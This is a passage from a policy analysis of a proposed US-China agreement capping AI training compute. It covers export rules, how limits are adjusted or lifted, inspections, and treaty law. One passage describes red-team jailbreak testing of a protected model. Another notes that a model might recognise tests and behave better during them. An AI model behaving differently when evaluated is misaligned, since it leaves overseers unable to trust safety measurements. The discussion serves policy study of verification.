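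National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the other provisions. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports. Chip factories must check more carefully who designed the chips they make. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the terms could still change.

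The rule also exempts one commercial use. A Chinese company may rent more than the limit if it uses the chips only for a commercial recommender system, the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The data centre has to notify the department. This exemption has the usual weakness of exemptions based on use, because someone must confirm that the chips are not also being used to train a language model.

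The rule has mixed effects on the prospects for a deal. It gives Washington something to trade, because an official can loosen a licence more easily than Congress can repeal a law. It also gives Beijing another reason to think that the United States wants to keep it in second place. GZERO Media considers the rule a calibrated attempt to tighten weak controls without antagonising China too much, and expects Congress to add more. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between strict controls and open sales. That would make a deal harder to negotiate, since China would feel too little pressure to sign and see too little benefit in signing.

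### Civilian and military research

A deal about commercial AI would also have to address military AI, and the two are hard to separate. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a power grid. MacCarthy reports that officials in each country fear the other could use advanced models to attack its networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on how to distil leading models, mainly to capture their step-by-step reasoning. Customers also pay for reasoning ability when they use a model to plan a delivery route or check a contract.

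A deal that exempted military work would let a government hire a company to train a forbidden model under a defence contract, then allow the company to use the methods in its products. But if the deal covered military work, inspectors would need to enter some of the most secret buildings in both countries. Scher and Thiergart warn that even a rule requiring countries to declare all medium-sized data centres would expose sites that run classified networks.

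A limited exemption, which would let each country keep a fixed number of chips at sites that inspectors never enter, might be easier to accept. With 5,000 H100s, a military laboratory could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days, but a run of 10²⁶ would take about 19 months. Each government would know the worst that the other could do with its exempt chips. Both would still have to worry about undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which would need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes.

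### Moving to a third country

A company that dislikes the rules in California or Hangzhou could train its models somewhere else. Chinese companies have already used rented chips to move such work quickly. The November rule applies based on ownership, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by putting its servers in Malaysia, but it might by changing its ownership. If its founders started a new company in Singapore with local investors, a regulator would have to decide whether the new company counted as Chinese. An American start-up could do the same in the Gulf to escape a treaty ceiling.

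Control over chips would stop many of these moves. The United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they end up, and could refuse them to any data centre that did not follow the treaty's limits. This power will weaken as China exports its own hardware. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, NDTV reports, and Washington hurried to make a counteroffer. Under a treaty, both countries would therefore need to attach the same conditions to the chips they sell, while each is using chip sales to win allies.

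Third countries would want something in return. The five countries named in the November rule had no say in it, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that American officials can add more. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) raises the wider concern that countries outside the contest will have little influence over rules that shape their own use of AI. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Washington and Beijing offered steady supplies of chips in exchange for such disclosures, Malaysian companies could plan their investments, and developers trying to avoid detection would have one fewer country to operate in.

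## How would the rules change, and how would they end?

A developer that wants to train a large model in 2029 may have to order chips and arrange a data centre in 2027. Its lenders will ask whether the training run will still be legal when the building is ready. The two governments can't safely promise that, because better methods may by then get far more capability out of the same compute. If they fix the limit for years, it may stop protecting anyone, but if they can change it overnight, few lenders will finance a project near it.

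Companies can plan around a changing limit if they know when it can change and by how much. Suppose the governments may change the limit once a year, by at most a factor of three. A project planned at a ninth of today's limit would then stay legal through two cuts, and a lender could work that out before agreeing to a loan.

### Four ways to change a limit

The simplest way to change the rules is through scheduled reviews. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years, though they concede that AI may move too fast even for that. Because the dates would be known in advance, companies would tend to invest just after a review and wait just before one, and lobbyists could plan around the dates too.

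Automatic adjustment replaces the meeting with a formula. For example, the deal might cut the compute limit by two-thirds every year to offset better training methods. Anyone could calculate the limit for 2030, and lobbyists would have little to influence once the governments had signed. But estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that the first formula would probably be wrong, and it would stay wrong until someone reopened the deal.

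A formula can also set limits according to the level of danger instead of the date. Gan models a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is capped at roughly 1 percent a month. A developer that reaches the cap slows down just enough to stay under it, and can speed up again as safety research makes its models less dangerous. Gan also limits the delay in reaching any level of capability to 12 months, so that a rival has no time to overtake.

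The ceiling and the deadline can conflict. Without new safety research, the last model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows for the whole path. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings alone would take 34 months, and the governments would have to miss the deadline or exceed the ceiling. Nobody has measured this productivity. The ceiling also depends on assessors being able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 2 percent one, when every company would want them to report the lower figure.

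A technical body could change the rules faster than any conference. In the MIRI draft, the body's head may change the compute thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. A company could therefore start a lawful training run and find it banned the next day. The body would also need experts in frontier training, many of whom would come from the companies it regulates and might hope to return to them.

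The Chemical Weapons Convention gives industry more warning. If its executive council recommends a technical change to the annexes and no member state objects within 90 days, the change normally takes effect 180 days after approval. That delay is workable for chemical plants, but an AI developer could use it to finish several of the training runs that the change was meant to stop.

The rules would be most stable if both governments had to approve any amendment, since either could refuse. But lobbyists would then target the two presidents, who could trade a higher limit for a tariff cut unrelated to safety.

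| Method | What a lender can plan on | Where companies would apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | No change before a known date | The months before each review |
| Automatic formula | The limit for any future year | The original negotiations, then the measurements |
| Technical body | Little, unless the deal restricts its powers | Expert staff and their future careers |
| Amendment by both governments | No change unless both agree | Presidents and trade negotiators |

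Negotiators could combine these methods by writing a range into the deal, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and letting the technical body move the limit within it once a year. Lenders would plan for the bottom of the range, and a captured technical body could raise the limit no higher than the top. The body could still cut the limit in an emergency, but it would need both governments' agreement to raise it above the range.

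### What would justify lifting the limits?

In the fullest study of this question, Finke surveys the exit clauses of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds none that specifies when the treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. The clauses mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the compute used to train a model. In this scenario, some countries outside the deal could still develop frontier AI, though with much less capability. Members cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. The United States keeps its present lead over China. Finke also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but expect it to raise economic growth substantially. Finke's evidence for that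 fear is a 2023 statement signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, who do not speak for their governments. Trump's remarks this autumn suggest much less alarm.

The paper distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the deal. It judges each by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it), sovereignty (whether a government keeps a way out), ease of verification, and precedent. The table gives Finke's grades on the first three.

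| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | High | Not graded |

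A fixed time limit is easy to check, but it has no connection to whether AI has become safe. Developers who expect the deal to lapse can also spend its last year preparing to expand. An absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because years without incidents in small models reveal little about large ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. A global project would let its members balance speed against safety without racing one another, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

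Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy, but Finke does not think anyone can yet define it well enough for a treaty. The paper therefore recommends a five-year deal. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the rules, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the deal by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could leave with four months' notice.

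The recommendation makes sense given how little anyone knows, but if the two rivals can't agree on what safety means, which is quite likely, the limits expire whether or not AI is safe. Under the MIRI draft, disagreement keeps the limits in place, because the draft has no end date and permanently raising a limit takes both governments' consent. A company would much prefer Finke's version. A government that feared superintelligence above all would prefer MIRI's, and so might a government that was happy to see its rival's companies held back.

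### Could rivals agree that alignment is solved?

Scher and colleagues suggest that the limits might end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and there is an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. Lifting the limits would help American developers most, because they have far more compute. That would give Washington a reason to accept thin evidence that the conditions had been met, and Beijing a reason to keep asking for more. These incentives might reverse if Chinese developers took the lead.

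An expert panel would not remove this problem. Finke considers asking a panel whether the deal would substantially lower the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years. Honest experts already disagree about that, and a panel with equal numbers from each country could split along national lines. Finke suggests starting with a survey of American and Chinese experts, but expects many contradictory answers at first.

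Narrower tests look more promising. For misuse, Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. Many succeeded on some of the ten test questions, but none succeeded on all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whether the model passed depended on who attacked it and for how long. Under a treaty, each government could choose its own attackers, and a model would pass only if both teams failed.

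Even a clean result would prove less than it seems to. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

If a model completes 30,000 trials without failing, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day at that rate. The true rate could be higher if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

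To address the risk of rogue AI, Finke suggests requiring researchers to explain a capable model's outputs using a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. No agreed version of this test exists, and a rival could check the explanation only with access to the model's parameters. To address social disruption, each government would file a plan to handle effects such as job losses. Officials could easily confirm that a plan exists, but not that it would work.

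Rivals could probably agree that two hostile teams failed to break a particular model in sixty days, but they are much less likely to agree that alignment is solved. That is a reason to raise the limit in small steps, each tied to a narrow test that both sides chose before they knew who would benefit.

### A three-year limit

Suppose the two countries agree on a three-year limit with a review every year. The limits and test periods below are invented.

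| Month | What happens | Largest lawful training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The deal takes effect | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 12 | Both countries' teams fail to break the largest new models | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 18 | Washington suspects a secret data centre in China | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 19 | Inspectors visit and find an aluminium smelter | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 24 | Second review | Depends on new tests |
| 36 | The deal expires unless both countries extend it | No treaty limit |

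When the old limit returns in month 18, an American developer is on day 20 of a training run on 20,000 chips. The full run would use 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and take 36 days at the rate used in earlier examples. The developer has already used about 1.4 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the old limit. Deleting the half-trained model would waste lawful work, but finishing it would break the limit. The deal could instead require the developer to save the model, encrypted so that neither the company nor its government can open it alone. The chips could serve customers in the meantime. Leaving them idle for thirty days would cost the developer about $43 million if they normally rent for $3 an hour each.

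Under the MIRI draft, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Once the executive council approves an inspection, inspectors must get access within 24 hours. But approval needs consensus, so Beijing could block a visit to its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A deal between two countries could let an inspection go ahead unless both agreed to cancel it.

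The deal also needs a rule for ending the emergency. The lower limit could lapse after thirty days if inspectors got in and found nothing, and continue if the accused government kept them out. This would stop a country from freezing its rival's industry with a single unproven claim. Repeated claims are harder to deal with, because the MIRI draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country. If each one suspended the higher limit for a week, companies would be without it for 140 days of the year. The deal could limit automatic suspensions to one or two a year. American companies would probably have more large runs under way, so each suspension would hurt them more, and Beijing would have less reason to hesitate before accusing Washington.

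A yearly review may also come too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a complete three-year pause in which both countries keep adding chips. As with a one-sided halt, a follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. If it restarts at month 12, it needs 8.6 months, and if it restarts at month 24, it needs only 5.7, because it has more chips by then. The leader then has about half as long to respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models is the same as when the pause began.

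More monitoring can make up for this, at a price. If inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the victim has w months to respond, the chance of catching the programme in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

With the payoffs chosen for the example, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unattractive. Maintaining that chance takes about twice as much monitoring at month 24 as at the start. Neither country would pay for more than about 1.7 times the initial amount, so the pause stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, before the second yearly review. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last through month 31.8. At the original monitoring cost, it can last until month 25.5 if both countries carry out the same verified safety research.

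Because the payoffs are invented and the model does not cover a limit that rises in the second year, the direction of the result is more believable than the dates. Inspections would have to become more frequent as chips accumulate, and a second review at month 18 would be safer than one at month 24. In the example, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9 if a country needs two months to restart. Sealed half-trained models and working data centres would shorten that delay, so the permitted capacity that makes a breakout easier also makes the threat to respond more credible.

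### Treaty or executive agreement

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two years later the nuclear test-ban treaty failed with only 48 votes. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote if he already has the legal authority to carry it out. Trump and Xi could sign one at a summit.

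As a middle route, both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by simple majority. President Nixon used this route for the 1972 interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for commitments that limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers would argue about whether a general-purpose AI model counts as an armament.

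An executive agreement is easier to abandon than a treaty. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left it, rejoined and left again. But Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate.

For a company and its lenders, the domestic law behind the deal matters more than the deal's title. A president's signature alone would not normally make it an offence for a private developer to train a model. Congress passed a separate law in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons treaty to American businesses. A later president might leave an AI deal within months but could not repeal a law like that without Congress.

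Domestic law also limits what an international technical body can do. In 2006, in a case about how much methyl bromide American farmers could use, a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol were not law that American courts could enforce. If a technical body lowered an AI threshold, a US agency would probably have to adopt the new figure before it bound anyone, unless Congress had already provided for such changes to take effect. In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the regulators, so a company could learn less from a deal's legal form.

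### Notice, suspension and unfinished projects

Proposals differ on how much notice a country should give before leaving. Finke chose four months to match the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started building one. That is shorter than most notice periods in a study Finke cites of 86 international agreements. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, which leaves time to remove or disable the departing country's large clusters. If the United States left, it would lose chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a president who wanted to leave would be tempted to ignore the clause. Investors would also have to consider that a political decision to withdraw could destroy their data centres.

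Notice of withdrawal protects the other side only if the limits and inspections continue until the notice period ends. Otherwise a country could announce its departure and start a forbidden training run the same day. An AI deal should also require a full new notice period if a country cancels its notice and later decides to leave after all. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day.

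Suspension is a milder response than withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-country treaty lets the other side suspend all or part of it. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Except in urgent cases, the suspending country should first allow at least three months for objections, which is longer than many large training runs take. An AI deal would therefore need its own faster procedure, with a list of which duties stop and which continue.

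New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had no suspension clause. Russia suspended its participation anyway in 2023, accusing the United States of violations. It said it would still respect the limits on warheads, but inspections did not resume and both countries stopped sharing data. The treaty expired in February 2026. An AI limit would be worth little without inspections or shared data, because each government would have to guess how the other was using its chips.

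The incident channel should stay open if the limits are suspended, because accidents are most dangerous when the two governments trust each other least. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that such a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Keeping the channel legally separate from the limits would help it survive their suspension.

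Licensed projects need their own terms for the end of the deal. If the deal expires because both governments consider larger models safe, a licensed developer can finish its work, although its licence loses value once competitors no longer need one. If the deal collapses, the same developer may hold the most advanced half-trained model in the country, and its government may order it to finish training it. The Vienna Convention preserves rights that the two states acquired under a treaty before it ended, but only domestic law or a contract with the government could protect a private company's licence.

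A wind-down clause could keep finished models legal and give developers 90 days to complete licensed runs under their own country's inspectors. If a safety test had caused the alarm, the models concerned would stay sealed. Inspectors from the other country would leave but remain bound by their secrecy agreements.

The safety terms may need to last longer than the limits on training. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the leading country safely completes its development, but a 79 percent chance if the follower then completes its own with less effective safety research. Both figures come from a scenario with a very high starting risk, but the gap is a reason to keep sharing safety methods and test results after companies are free to train larger models.
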